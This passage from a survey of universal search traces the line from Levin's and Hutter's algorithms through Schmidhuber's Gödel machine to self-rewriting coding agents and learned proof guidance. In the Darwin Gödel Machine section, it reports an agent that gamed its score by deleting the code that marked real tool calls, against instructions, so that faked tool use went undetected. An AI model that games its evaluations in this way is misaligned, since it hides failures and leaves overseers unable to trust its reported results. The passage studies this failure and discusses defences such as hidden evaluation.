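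Since process A does not use x, the computer can keep A's list and continue it on the next input. Hutter points out that the algorithm therefore adds c_p to its total running time only once. Even so, for a 100-bit proof a user would have to run the program on 10²⁷ inputs before c_p averaged one second per input.

In *the best algorithm ever*, Sheffield (2023) compares the method to telling someone who wants the optimal algorithm to find the best one, prove that it works, and then run it. Finding the algorithm and proving that it works take the same time whatever the input, so they count as a constant. Programmers already tried to follow this advice, but Hutter showed that it is itself an algorithm, with a bound on how long it takes.

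The word "shortest" in the title of Hutter's 2002 paper refers to a consequence of the theorem. If p* is the shortest program that provably computes the function, however slow it is, Hutter's algorithm adds a fixed number of bits to it, and the combination is as fast as any provable program apart from the overhead in the theorem. Longer and cleverer programs can't improve on its order of growth, and Hutter writes that looking for them saves at most a finite number of steps. According to the table, that number could be 10³⁰⁹.

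### One proof for every input

Deductive search is useful because a proof of correctness covers every input. Users therefore don't have to check each answer, and developers can safely build the program into other software, where a rare wrong answer might go unnoticed.

But someone with a single input only needs a program that gives the right answer on that input. Levin's search would accept a program that does this but fails on other inputs, while the proof search would reject it because it can't be proved correct on every input.

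A more serious problem is that a good program may have no proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow raised this in "Universal Search", a 2003 post on the blog *Computational Complexity*. Hutter's algorithm is only as fast as the best program with a provable running time. There could well be a factoring method that works well in practice but for which nobody can prove correctness or a time bound. Levin's search would find and use such a method, because it checks only the answers.

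Hutter considers requiring a proof a rather weak restriction for well-specified problems, such as solving a combinatorial puzzle or computing the digits of π, because people usually prove that their algorithms for these work and often prove good time bounds too. This is a fair description of textbook algorithms, but they are a biased sample because methods without proofs are less likely to get into textbooks. Finding such proofs automatically has also been difficult. A 2023 benchmark contains 16,197 problems that call for proof by induction. In each, the task is to prove that a short program and a fast program generate the same sequence of whole numbers. The best standard prover solved 504 of them (3%) without help.

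When answers are easy to check, a computer can run Hutter's and Levin's searches side by side, each at half speed. Without a quick check, Levin's search loses its advantage, and neither method can use a heuristic that lacks a proof.

### A specification in place of a verifier

Deductive search can work on problems whose answers can't be checked quickly. For example, the obvious way to check a claimed value for the billionth digit of π is to compute the digit again, and Levin's search would have to do this for every program that proposes one. Hutter's algorithm needs only a formal definition of π and a proof that some program meets that definition. It can also decide that a logical formula has no solution, which Levin's search can never do.

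In exchange, the user has to state formally what the program should do. When p* is an existing program, this takes no extra work, because the program serves as its own specification. Its replacement must reproduce every output exactly, including any that result from bugs. Otherwise, someone has to write the specification. Hutter concedes that for poorly specified problems the theorem "does not help at all".

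Participants in an online discussion of automated theorem proving disagreed about how much this matters. One wrote that a program able to write other programs would be extremely useful. Another replied that users would still have to specify what they wanted, and doubted that this was substantially easier than programming. The counterexample was public-key cryptography, where no feasible program should be able to work out the private key from the public one. Writing down that requirement is easy compared with designing a system that meets it. Another reply said that such a search would need an extraordinarily powerful theorem prover. The defender of automated programming agreed, adding that even clever humans have not managed to prove the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

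How much shorter a formal specification is than the program depends on the kind of program. A payroll system consists largely of rules about who gets paid what, so a formal statement of all the rules would be almost as long as the program. Multiplication and factoring can be defined in a line or two, and the hard part is finding a fast method. The same is true of much of the arithmetic in AI training. But nobody has a formal definition of a training method that "produces a capable and honest model", so Hutter's theorem can't be applied to the search for one.

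Searching for the fastest program also makes omissions in a specification more dangerous. Suppose a user asks for a sorting program but requires only that its output be in ascending order. A human programmer would know what the user meant, but the fastest program that meets this requirement prints an empty list, and its proof of correctness is valid. Hutter's own version avoids this mistake because p* must determine one output for each input, though p* can still define the wrong function.

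### An additive overhead that is larger than the multiplicative one

Hutter's algorithm replaces most of Levin's multiplicative overhead with additive overhead, which makes it faster only on large enough inputs. For example, suppose a 50-bit program solves an inversion problem, and the proof that it is correct and fast has 200 bits. Levin's search takes up to about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times as long as the program. Hutter's takes about five times as long, plus 5 × 10⁶⁶ steps, leaving aside the middle term. By these bounds, Hutter's method is faster only when the program itself needs more than 10⁵¹ steps, or more than 10³⁴ years at a billion steps a second. If the program needs only 1,000 steps per input and the computer keeps the list of proofs, Hutter's method takes less total time after about 10⁴⁸ inputs.

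The example is typical, because a proof about a program has to contain the program. The exponent in c_p is therefore always larger than the one in Levin's factor of 2^(l(p)).

The multiplicative overhead can also return. Some programs provably give the right answer but have no good time bound that is quick to calculate. Hutter mentions programs for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, and many numerical programs. The only bound may be the running time itself, which B can find by running the program and counting its steps. Then time_(t_p)(x) is as large as the running time, and the factor rises from 5 to 5 + d_p. A program that counts the steps of p has to include p, so t_p is at least about as long as p. For a 50-bit program, d_p would then be around 5 × 10³¹, much larger than Levin's factor.

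*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) offers a simpler algorithm that Chedid says avoids the exponential cost. Given a budget of t steps, it examines all proofs of up to log₂ t bits, runs the best program they establish for t steps, and then doubles the budget. Chedid derives a bound of O(l(f)²) · t_p(x), where f is the proof the search uses. The derivation assumes that the search stops before its budget exceeds t_p(x). But the algorithm doesn't reach a proof of l(f) bits until the budget is at least 2^(l(f)), so it still has the exponential cost, which the assumption leaves out of the bound. For a program that takes 1,000 steps and has a 100-bit proof, the formula gives about 10⁷ steps if its hidden constant is 1, while the algorithm can't find the proof until its budget reaches about 10³⁰.

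Hutter hoped that better theorem provers would shrink the constants and make the method more practical, perhaps for restricted classes of problems. He also suggested, though he called this more speculative, that transparent proofs would reduce c_p and d_p to their logarithms. These proofs are written in a special format that lets a computer check them exponentially faster under certain circumstances. Faster checking alone seems unlikely to reduce the constants that much. If checking a proof took just one step, c_p for a 1,000-bit proof would fall only from about 10³⁰⁹ to about 10³⁰³, because there would be just as many proofs to check. Ordering the proofs so that the right one comes early could save far more time, and later systems learn to do this from experience.

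Fortnow said the constants in both searches "go beyond huge". Schmidhuber thinks additive constants are generally preferable to multiplicative ones, but writes that one may regard both searches as academic exercises that show how little O() notation can mean in practice. Hutter ends his paper by asking whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs will typically lead to programs that are fast or slow on inputs of practical size. He thought the known examples suggested slow ones, but allowed that this might only reflect our inability to do better.

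### Problems that have no fastest program

Some problems have no fastest program. Blum's 1967 theorem states that, for any computable margin fixed in advance, there are problems for which every program can be beaten by that margin on all but finitely many inputs. If the margin is exponential, a program that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on large inputs can be replaced by one that takes about 1,000, and that program by another that takes about 10 on inputs that are large enough for it too. The series never ends, because each new program may need larger inputs before it becomes faster.

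Hutter avoids a conflict with Blum's theorem by considering only programs that have a proof of correctness. Blum's theorem applies to Hutter's algorithm too, so on a problem of Blum's kind, another program is faster by more than any constant factor. That program can't have a proof of correctness in the system that process A searches. If it did, A would find the proof, and Hutter's theorem would guarantee that his algorithm was slower by at most a constant factor plus a constant. So even on these problems the algorithm is optimal among provable programs, but it is far from optimal among all programs.

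It is less clear whether this affects problems that anyone cares about, since Blum constructed his examples specifically to prove the theorem. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) reports a widespread view that no natural problem behaves this way. *Speedup for Natural Problems and Noncomputability* (Monroe, 2009) mentions a suspicion that whole-number multiplication and matrix multiplication have a slight speed-up of this type, partly because people have found so many algorithms for them, about 13 and 18 respectively. Strassen's kind of algorithm multiplies large matrices by repeatedly applying a recipe for small ones, and it has also been proved that no single recipe of this kind is the best.

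A program can, however, switch to better recipes as the matrices grow. Sheffield applies Hutter's theorem to this case. Suppose that for every ε above zero, however small, somebody could prove that some program multiplies two n-by-n matrices in O(n^(2+ε)) steps. Each ε may need a different program, but Hutter's algorithm matches all of them up to constants, so its own exponent is no larger than 2 + ε for every ε. This conclusion holds even though nobody will ever run the algorithm, and it requires only that the programs have proofs and reasonable time bounds.

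Monroe's main result concerns a more natural candidate for endless speed-up, the problem of recognising tautologies, which are logical formulas that are true whatever values their variables take. Levin's search is optimal for finding values that make a formula true, but recognising a tautology requires showing that no values make it false. Monroe proves that tautologies have no best program, even ignoring polynomial factors, if and only if every program for recognising machines that don't stop within t steps is slow on some particular machine that never stops. Slow here means that the program's running time on that machine grows faster than any polynomial in t. A programmer could improve such a program by adding a line that recognises the machine at once, but the condition would then apply to the improved program too. Hutter's algorithm could use the improved program only if its axioms were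 strong enough to prove that the machine never stops. Monroe's condition would imply that P and NP differ, so proving it is at least as hard as proving that they differ.

Hutter's algorithm also can't be proved correct within its own proof system, if that system is consistent. Such a proof would show that the system's axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this kind can't prove that. The first report described the combined fastest and shortest program as "provably equivalent" to p*, but Hutter dropped the word "provably" in the 2002 paper and credited Peter van Emde Boas with pointing out the difficulty. Sheffield considers this unimportant, since nobody would knowingly use inconsistent axioms. Users do have to trust the axioms, though, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, so A would list every program as correct and C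 might print anything.

### Lemmas that serve many programs

Finally, deductive search can reuse what it proves about one program when it considers others. A failed test shows only that one program is wrong on one input, whereas a proof that the order of addition doesn't affect a total applies to every program that adds whole numbers in a different order, and it doesn't have to be repeated. Suppose that 120 bits of a 200-bit proof establish a lemma that is already in a library of 1,024 lemmas. Citing the lemma takes 10 bits, so the proof shrinks to 90 bits and the number of candidate proofs falls by a factor of 2¹¹⁰. Ray Solomonoff proposed shortening programs in the same way in 1985. As Chedid describes the idea, a new program could consist largely of short references to solutions of earlier problems, which would make it much shorter and therefore much quicker to find.

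Process A doesn't get this benefit because it examines each proof separately and stores no lemmas, so a proof that needs a lemma has to include it in full. Practical systems for deductive program synthesis, which derive programs using logical rules, do reuse their rules. MIT's *Lecture 25* traces the approach to Burstall and Darlington, who in 1977 described how to transform a simple, slow program step by step into a faster one that computes the same function.

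Their example was the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The definition f(x+2) = f(x+1) + f(x), with f(0) = f(1) = 1, is already a program, but it calculates the same values over and over. Computing f(40) this way takes more than 331 million calls to f. The transformation begins by defining a new function that returns two neighbouring values at once:

g(x) = ⟨f(x+1), f(x)⟩

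The next pair, g(x+1), is ⟨f(x+2), f(x+1)⟩. Replacing f(x+2) with its definition gives ⟨f(x+1) + f(x), f(x+1)⟩, and g(x) already contains both f(x+1) and f(x). So if g(x) = ⟨u, v⟩, then g(x+1) = ⟨u + v, u⟩. The new program computes f(40) with about 40 additions. Every step of the derivation replaces an expression with an equal one, so the new program is correct, and the derivation establishes the improvement for all inputs.

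Someone has to think of introducing g without guidance from the rules. Burstall and Darlington called this the "eureka" step, and the rest is nearly mechanical. In 1979 Manna and Waldinger tried to derive programs from purely logical specifications and met the same difficulty. To derive a program that tests whether a number is smaller than everything in a list, their method has to split the problem into cases for empty and non-empty lists. If the list is empty, the answer is trivially true. Otherwise, the program compares the number with the first item and then calls itself on the rest. The rules allow a split on any condition, so the user has to know to split on whether the list is empty.

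According to the MIT lecture, the most common complaint about deductive systems is this difficulty of knowing which rule to apply. Some derivations also take a very large number of steps, and each new field needs additional rules. The best-known success, a system called Spiral, generates low-level routines for signal processing. Its designers gave it rules for a very narrow field and strategies for applying them, and it can now derive fast code from a high-level specification without help. In many areas this code is much faster than what experts write by hand. Spiral works because people supplied the knowledge of where to look, which Hutter's algorithm replaces with exhaustive enumeration.

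Schmidhuber complains that Hutter's search, like Levin's, ignores experience from earlier tasks. It can keep its list of proved programs for one function, but for another function it goes through the same proofs in the same order. The proof search, process A, is also fixed, so it would not change even if a short proof showed that another way of searching would be a million times faster.

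## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself when it finds a proof

To avoid the fixed proof search in Hutter's algorithm, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its proof search. *Gödel Machines* describes how the program makes a change only after proving that switching now gives more expected utility than continuing to search. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves. The Gödel machine is still theoretical, but since 2025 several research groups have built systems that rewrite their own code and rely on tests instead of proofs.

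### A program that contains a description of itself

Levin's and Hutter's searches take one input and return one answer. A Gödel machine has a single life of up to T time steps, during which it acts on its environment and collects rewards. Its software starts with two parts that run side by side: a problem solver, which can be any existing method, and a proof searcher. Its goal is to maximise a utility function u, typically the expected sum of all rewards r from the present step t to the end:

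u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Searching for proofs uses up part of the machine's lifetime, so it lowers u unless it leads to something better. Hutter's bound includes this search time in the constant c_p, which O() notation omits.

To prove anything about its own future, the machine needs axioms about everything that affects it:

| Subject of the axioms | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Unless a jump is due, the instruction pointer goes up by 1 at each step |
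| Rewards and costs | Total reward goes up by 3 whenever a certain input equals 11 |
| Environment | Inputs follow one of a given set of probability distributions |
| Mathematics | The rules of arithmetic and probability |
| Initial software | Bits 7 to 9 of the memory start as 010 |
| Utility | The formula for u |

A program can contain a complete description of itself without circularity, because it can include a routine that prints the whole program, including the routine itself.

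The searcher produces proofs by running programs that Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, which build a proof line by line with a few special instructions. One instruction adds an axiom, and another applies a rule of inference to earlier lines. No instruction can add an invalid line, so the finished proof needs no separate check. A third instruction reads part of the memory and adds what it finds as a theorem. This lets the machine establish a program's output by running it, which is sometimes faster than deriving it from the axioms.

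### One rewrite, step by step

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine would earn the most by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its initial solver begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the machine runs for 1,000,000 steps and the set-up takes 900,000. Pressing the lever takes one step and earns 1, and under the axioms no step can earn more.

1. A proof technique writes a short program, called *switchprog*, that replaces the machine's software with a loop that presses the lever. The replacement takes 10 steps.
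2. The technique picks a switching time that leaves room to finish the proof, say step 200,000. It proves that switching then would earn 799,990 over the remaining 800,000 steps.
3. It also proves a limit on what the machine could earn without this switch. The solver would continue its set-up, and the searcher could not complete another proof for at least 1,000 steps. Even if the searcher then found a perfect program, the machine could earn at most 799,000.
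4. The last line of the proof is the target theorem, which states that switching at step 200,000 has higher utility than not switching.
5. The technique calls an instruction named check(), which confirms that the last line has the right form and that there is still time. It sets a bit to record the decision, waits for step 200,000 to pass, and hands control to *switchprog*.

The proof needs only an upper limit on the utility of continuing, not its exact value. In this example the machine deletes its proof searcher, which Schmidhuber expects only in uninteresting environments. A more typical rewrite would double the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines or change the order in which it tries proofs. The machine can even change its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is an improvement according to the current one.

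### The optimality theorem and its limits

The machine adopts the first program for which it proves the target theorem. By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, if the utility function is formal and the axioms are consistent, the machine switches only when switching has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. Adopting the first such program is therefore not a greedy choice, although it looks like one.

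This follows from the switching condition. If the machine doesn't switch, the searcher keeps running, so the utility of not switching already takes into account every program the searcher would later find and adopt. If a much better program were likely to turn up soon, waiting would have the higher utility and the target theorem would be false. This is why step 3 had to allow for a perfect program that arrives 1,000 steps later.

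The argument needs true axioms, since consistent axioms can still be false. If the lever is broken but the axioms imply that it works, the machine will find a valid proof and make a bad switch.

"Globally optimal" also means only that a switch is better than waiting for what the present searcher would go on to find, so an excellent rewrite makes no difference if finding its proof would take longer than the machine's lifetime. The theorem doesn't predict how often the machine will switch. If the machine never finds a useful proof, it runs its initial solver to the end and loses the time it spent searching. Schmidhuber acknowledges that in some environments no target theorem has a proof, and that people usually can't tell in advance whether a provable improvement exists.

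Self-rewriting does not extend what a computer can compute, either. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes proving that an agent has improved under some utility function from proving that it can solve tasks beyond its resources.

The switching condition also makes proofs harder to find, because the machine must prove that its own searcher won't soon find something much better. The limit of 1 per step made this easy in the lever example, but most practical tasks have no such limit. The new software could instead keep a copy of the searcher, so that the machine gives up little by switching. The machine would then have to prove that its future self will make good decisions, which raises another problem.

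### A built-in guess about promising proofs

The initial searcher applies Levin's method to proof techniques. The designer assigns each technique w a prior probability P(w) at the start. In a language of K instructions, for example, a technique of n instructions could have probability K^(−n). In phase i, the searcher gives each technique 2^i · P(w) steps.

Suppose the language has 16 instructions, and a proof technique five instructions long writes a useful proof in 1,000 steps. The technique's probability is 16^(−5), or about one in a million. It succeeds in phase 30, when it gets 1,024 steps, and by then the search has taken at most about two billion steps. If the proof is long, Hutter's process A would take far more time to find it, because process A searches through proofs instead of the short programs that write them.

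A better prior shortens the search, as in Levin's method. The designer can also add useful theorems to the axioms so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them first. Schmidhuber leaves open which theorems would make a practical machine. The design therefore depends on induction from the start. The machine may later improve its prior if it can prove the change is worthwhile, and it can reuse successful techniques, as OOPS does.

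### Objections to requiring a proof

Many useful rewrites may have no proof. Schmidhuber replies that if nobody can prove a rewrite useful, "then humans cannot do much either". But people adopt changes without proof all the time. A programmer who tries two versions of a program and keeps the one that crashes less often has a good reason for the choice.

Schmidhuber's stronger answer, given to a related question, is that the axioms include probability theory, so the machine can prove statements about expected reward in an uncertain world, and it can use its observations as theorems. A proof could therefore conclude that, given certain test results, the new version has higher expected utility. But such a proof needs axioms about how test results relate to future performance. Someone has to choose those axioms, and no proof can show that they fit the real world.

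A Gödel machine has trouble justifying a switch to new software that keeps a proof searcher and also acts only on what it proves. The natural argument for the switch is that the new software will prove each of its decisions useful, and that whatever it proves is true. If the new software has the same axioms as the old, then to use this argument the machine must prove that everything provable from its own axioms is true. Such a proof would also show that the axioms are consistent, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out the proof if the axioms are consistent, as it does for Hutter's algorithm.

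Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, makes the restriction more precise. Such a system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can already prove. The machine therefore can't approve all of its successor's proofs in advance. It can often prove that a weaker system is trustworthy, but then each generation would need weaker axioms than the last.

Schmidhuber responds to the worry that later rewrites might be destructive by saying that a proof of the target theorem automatically shows that the change is good for all the further changes it leads to. Such a proof would show this, but the machine may be unable to find one. The lever program avoids this difficulty because it never proves anything again. The difficulty is most serious when the new software goes on rewriting itself, and these are the rewrites that matter most to repeated self-improvement.

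Researchers dropped the proof requirement because of a more practical objection. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that proving most changes to an AI system beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, giving a language model a tool for running tests seems helpful, but the tool may confuse the model, depending on its training and the task. In principle, one could derive the model's response to any given input from the hardware axioms, but this would mean working through the model's whole computation, and the axioms would still not specify which tasks people will give it. Trying the tool on a sample of tasks is much easier.

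### The Darwin Gödel Machine

No version of the Gödel machine was feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites a coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. It changes only the Python code around the model. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

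The system keeps an archive of agents and usually creates one new agent per iteration. It picks a parent at random, giving more weight to agents with higher benchmark scores and fewer working children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5 if it has no working children and 0.1 if it has four. An agent that solves 20% and has no working children has a weight of about 0.05, so the system occasionally picks weak agents.

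Another language model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on SWE-bench the best agents attempt another 140. An agent that can still edit code joins the archive even if it scores lower than its parent, because its descendants may do better.

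SWE-bench consists of problems from real software projects. Running 80 iterations on it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of smaller tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included an editor that can replace individual pieces of text, and a procedure that makes several attempts and uses a model to choose the best.

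Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the system without some of its parts:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The system always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The system always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

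When the first agent wrote all the changes, so that improved agents were not used to make further improvements, the system still gained 19 percentage points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference suggests that better agents also write better changes, but the comparison is not at equal cost, since the restricted version cost only about $10,000 to run. The archive made a larger difference, because without it one bad change could spoil everything that followed.

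The best agent scored 38% on 50 Polyglot tasks but 30.7% on the whole benchmark. Picking the highest scorer on a small sample favours agents that were lucky on it. The agent developed on SWE-bench carried over well to another model, raising the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%, but the agent developed on Polyglot with o3-mini added little more than one point when it used either of two Claude models.

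In a separate experiment, an agent gamed its score. The researchers wanted to stop the language model from faking tool use, which it sometimes did by writing out a command and an invented result. The agent's code put special markers around every real use of a tool, and the scoring program counted any markers in the model's own text as faked tool use. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly solving the problem. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes by removing the code that produced the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The model could still invent results, but the scoring program no longer detected them. The researchers had hidden the scoring program from the agents, and gaming was more frequent when they did not.

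### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent good at coding is also good at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, found only a weak connection between the two abilities. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the scores the Darwin Gödel Machine uses had a correlation of 0.29 with the best result among an agent's descendants.

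Their system instead rates an agent by the combined test results of its clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 5 of 10 tasks and its two children solve 2 of 10 each, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its children solve 6 and 8. A scores higher on its own, but its clade solves 30% of tasks and B's solves 60%, so the system is more likely to create the next agent from B. This measure had a correlation of 0.78 with the descendants' best result. When every agent counted equally, however many tests it had taken, the gap was smaller, at 0.51 against 0.41.

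The Huxley-Gödel Machine also spends less on testing weak agents. At each step it either creates a new agent or gives an existing one a single task. It creates an agent only if the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, so 800 tests allow about 55 agents. Wang and colleagues compared the two systems with the same language models and 800 tests each:

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
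|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The difference between 53.3% and 56.7% is only two tasks out of 60, so the saving in computing time is the clearer result. Part of that saving comes from running many steps in parallel. In a larger run with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The best agent then solved 40.1% of 207 new tasks, compared with 34.8% for the first agent, so the system had found general improvements. A leading human-designed agent with the same language model solved 39.6%, which is one task fewer than the best agent.

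Wang and colleagues prove that a system with perfect knowledge of how well each clade (an agent and its descendants) will turn out could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. They assume that proofs use no resources, that tests are repeatable and that only the final agent matters. Schmidhuber's machine has none of these advantages, since it has only one life and its search uses up part of it. The theorem supports judging agents by their descendants, but it does not give the actual system a Gödel machine's guarantee.

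### Successors in 2026

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive are fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the system to tasks other than coding and lets agents edit the procedure they use to propose and apply changes. This is closer to Schmidhuber's idea of a program that can rewrite its own method of improvement.

Other groups have improved the evidence behind each change. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent compare its attempts at several tasks, or its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another branch of the archive. A weakness that shows up in two failures is more likely to come from the agent's code than from a quirk of one task. With a Qwen model of 35 billion parameters, the method raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model. The same agent code scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro,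 which leaves Polyglot little room to measure further progress.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem, and the risk of gaming, by improving the evaluators along with the agents. One AI reviewer grades all the code for a set period. A new reviewer can then replace it only by doing better on a separate set of examples with known answers, and when one does, the system discards the old reviewer's grades. The coding agents also have to pass ordinary tests.

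On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the best agent solved 82.1% of tasks that the search had not used, compared with 75.0% for a version with a fixed evaluator. Both ran GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. In a standard agent, the same model solved 68.8% at low effort and 83.0% at high effort, so rewriting the code around the model helped almost as much as letting it reason longer.

### What changed when tests replaced proofs

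Testing made it possible to improve systems that nobody knows how to describe with useful axioms, but it doesn't guarantee that a change is an improvement. A benchmark score is evidence about similar tasks, and it can mislead when the sample is small or the search has tried many agents on the same benchmark. Testing also requires running each bad change before rejecting it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code.

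Proof would not have prevented the gaming. If the utility function had been the scoring program's output, removing the markers would have been a provable improvement. Schmidhuber's machine can't adopt a bogus utility function that scores worse under its present one, but this doesn't help if the present one measures the wrong thing. A better defence is to judge changes by something the agent can't influence. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes a system, AIDE², that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

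The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines also change much less than Schmidhuber had in mind. They edit the code around a language model but not its weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite the script that trains the model, but testing each change would mean training a model, which takes far more compute than running a few dozen coding tasks. Proof is more promising for the parts of that script that only need to become faster, because the old routine can serve as the specification for the new one.

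## AlphaProof and how experience chooses the path of a proof

To replace an old routine with a faster one, a computer still has to prove that the two agree. Hutter's algorithm tries all proofs in order of length, which takes far too long. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, learned which steps to try first by practicing on millions of problems. Language models have since gone much further. In November 2026, a mathematician working with one of them proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics.

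### Why the rules of inference give no direction

Rules of inference determine which steps a proof may contain, but not which steps are useful. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) illustrates this with a deliberately silly prover. It starts from k true statements, joins every pair with "and", then keeps repeating this with the results. The number of statements grows roughly as k, k², k⁴, k⁸. Starting from ten statements, the prover generates about 10³² true statements after five rounds, but none of them are interesting.

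Working backwards from the theorem helps, but not enough. Suppose a theorem has only one proof, which takes 40 steps, and the prover has 1,000 options at each step, such as lemmas to cite or terms to substitute. A blind search faces 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, paths. Each additional step multiplies that number by 1,000, so a computer 1,000 times faster can only search for proofs one step longer in the same time. Dean and Naibo recall in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* that the Lighthill Report, a 1973 British review of AI research, blamed this combinatorial explosion for the disappointing record of theorem provers.

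A guidance model is trained to give each possible next step in a proof a probability. If the right step gets probability q at each of 40 steps, a complete attempt succeeds with probability q⁴⁰, and the prover needs 1/q⁴⁰ attempts on average.

| Probability of the right step | Average number of attempts | Equivalent program length |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 (blind search) | 10¹²⁰ | 399 bits |
| 0.5 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 40 bits |
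| 0.9 | 68 | 6 bits |
| 0.99 | 1.5 | 0.6 bits |

The last column gives the length of a program to which Levin's search would assign the same probability. At 1,000 attempts a second, a prover would need about 35 years if its model gives the right step a probability of 0.5, and less than a tenth of a second if the probability is 0.9.

The model bases its probabilities on past proofs, so this part of the search is induction and can go wrong. Suppose the model assigns the right step a probability of 0.9 in 39 places but only one in a million in the remaining place. The average number of attempts is then 61 million, compared with 68 if all 40 steps had probability 0.9. Nearly all of those attempts are due to the single step that doesn't resemble earlier proofs, which is much like the "eureka" step in Burstall and Darlington's program derivations.

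### Levin's bound for trees of possible steps

This calculation is an example of a general bound. A search takes at most the running time of the solution divided by the probability that the model assigns to that solution. Levin's search satisfies this bound, up to a constant factor, with 2^(−l(p)) as the probability. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) proved a version for trees, where each branch is a choice of step, in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*.

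Their algorithm, Levin Tree Search, always continues from the partial solution with the lowest value of d/π, where d is the number of steps taken so far and π is the product of the probabilities that the model gave those steps. Suppose there are two options at every step, a favourite with probability 0.9 and an alternative with probability 0.1. Choosing the favourite five times gives a value of 5/0.59, or 8.5, and choosing it a sixth time gives 11.3. Choosing the alternative at the first step gives 1/0.1, or 10. So the search follows the favourite for five steps, then goes back to try the alternative first step, and then takes the sixth step with the favourite.

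Orseau and colleagues' theorem states that

steps tried ≤ the minimum of d(n)/π(n) over all solutions n

The proof of this bound resembles the argument for the Kraft inequality. Let c be the value of d/π at which the search reaches a solution. Every branch explored by then ends where d/π is at most c, so its length is at most c times its probability. The probabilities of the branches can't add up to more than 1, so their lengths can't add up to more than c. For the 40-step proof, the bound is about 2,700 steps if the model assigns each right step a probability of 0.9, and 4.4 × 10¹³ if it assigns 0.5.

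A prover that always follows the most probable branch, without dividing d by the probability, can miss a proof entirely. If its model is certain that the best step after adding 0 to an expression is to add 0 again, the prover may keep adding 0 forever and never explore a less probable branch that contains the proof. Dividing the number of steps, d, by the probability prevents this, because the value of the endless branch rises with each step until the other branch has the lower value.

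A prover can also draw complete attempts at random from the model, as in the table above. This works well when a theorem has many proofs, because their probabilities add up. With 1,000 40-step proofs, each with a probability of one in a million, random sampling takes about 1,000 attempts, or 40,000 steps. The bound for Levin Tree Search depends only on the best single proof, so it is 40 million steps. When there is one solution, tree search has the advantage because it never repeats an attempt. Orseau and colleagues tested Levin Tree Search and a form of sampling on 1,000 computer-generated levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. With a trained neural network as the guidance model, both methods, especially Levin Tree Search, were competitive with a leading planning program.

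A better search algorithm can't always make up for a poor model. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) cites a theorem that, for any guidance model, there are sets of problems on which every algorithm needs on the order of d/π steps in the worst case. Saving time on such problems requires improving the model, and the paper's own model is trained specifically to lower the bound on search time.

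### A prover that learns from its own proofs

A prover can supply the proofs that its guidance model learns from. *Some Combinations of Machine Learning and Theorem Proving* (Urban, 2024) describes a 2019 experiment on 57,880 problems from the Mizar Mathematical Library, a collection of formal mathematics. The automated prover E spent up to 10 seconds on each problem and solved 14,933 with its original strategy. A guidance model then learned from proofs, E tried again with the model's help, and the cycle repeated with the new proofs added to the training data.

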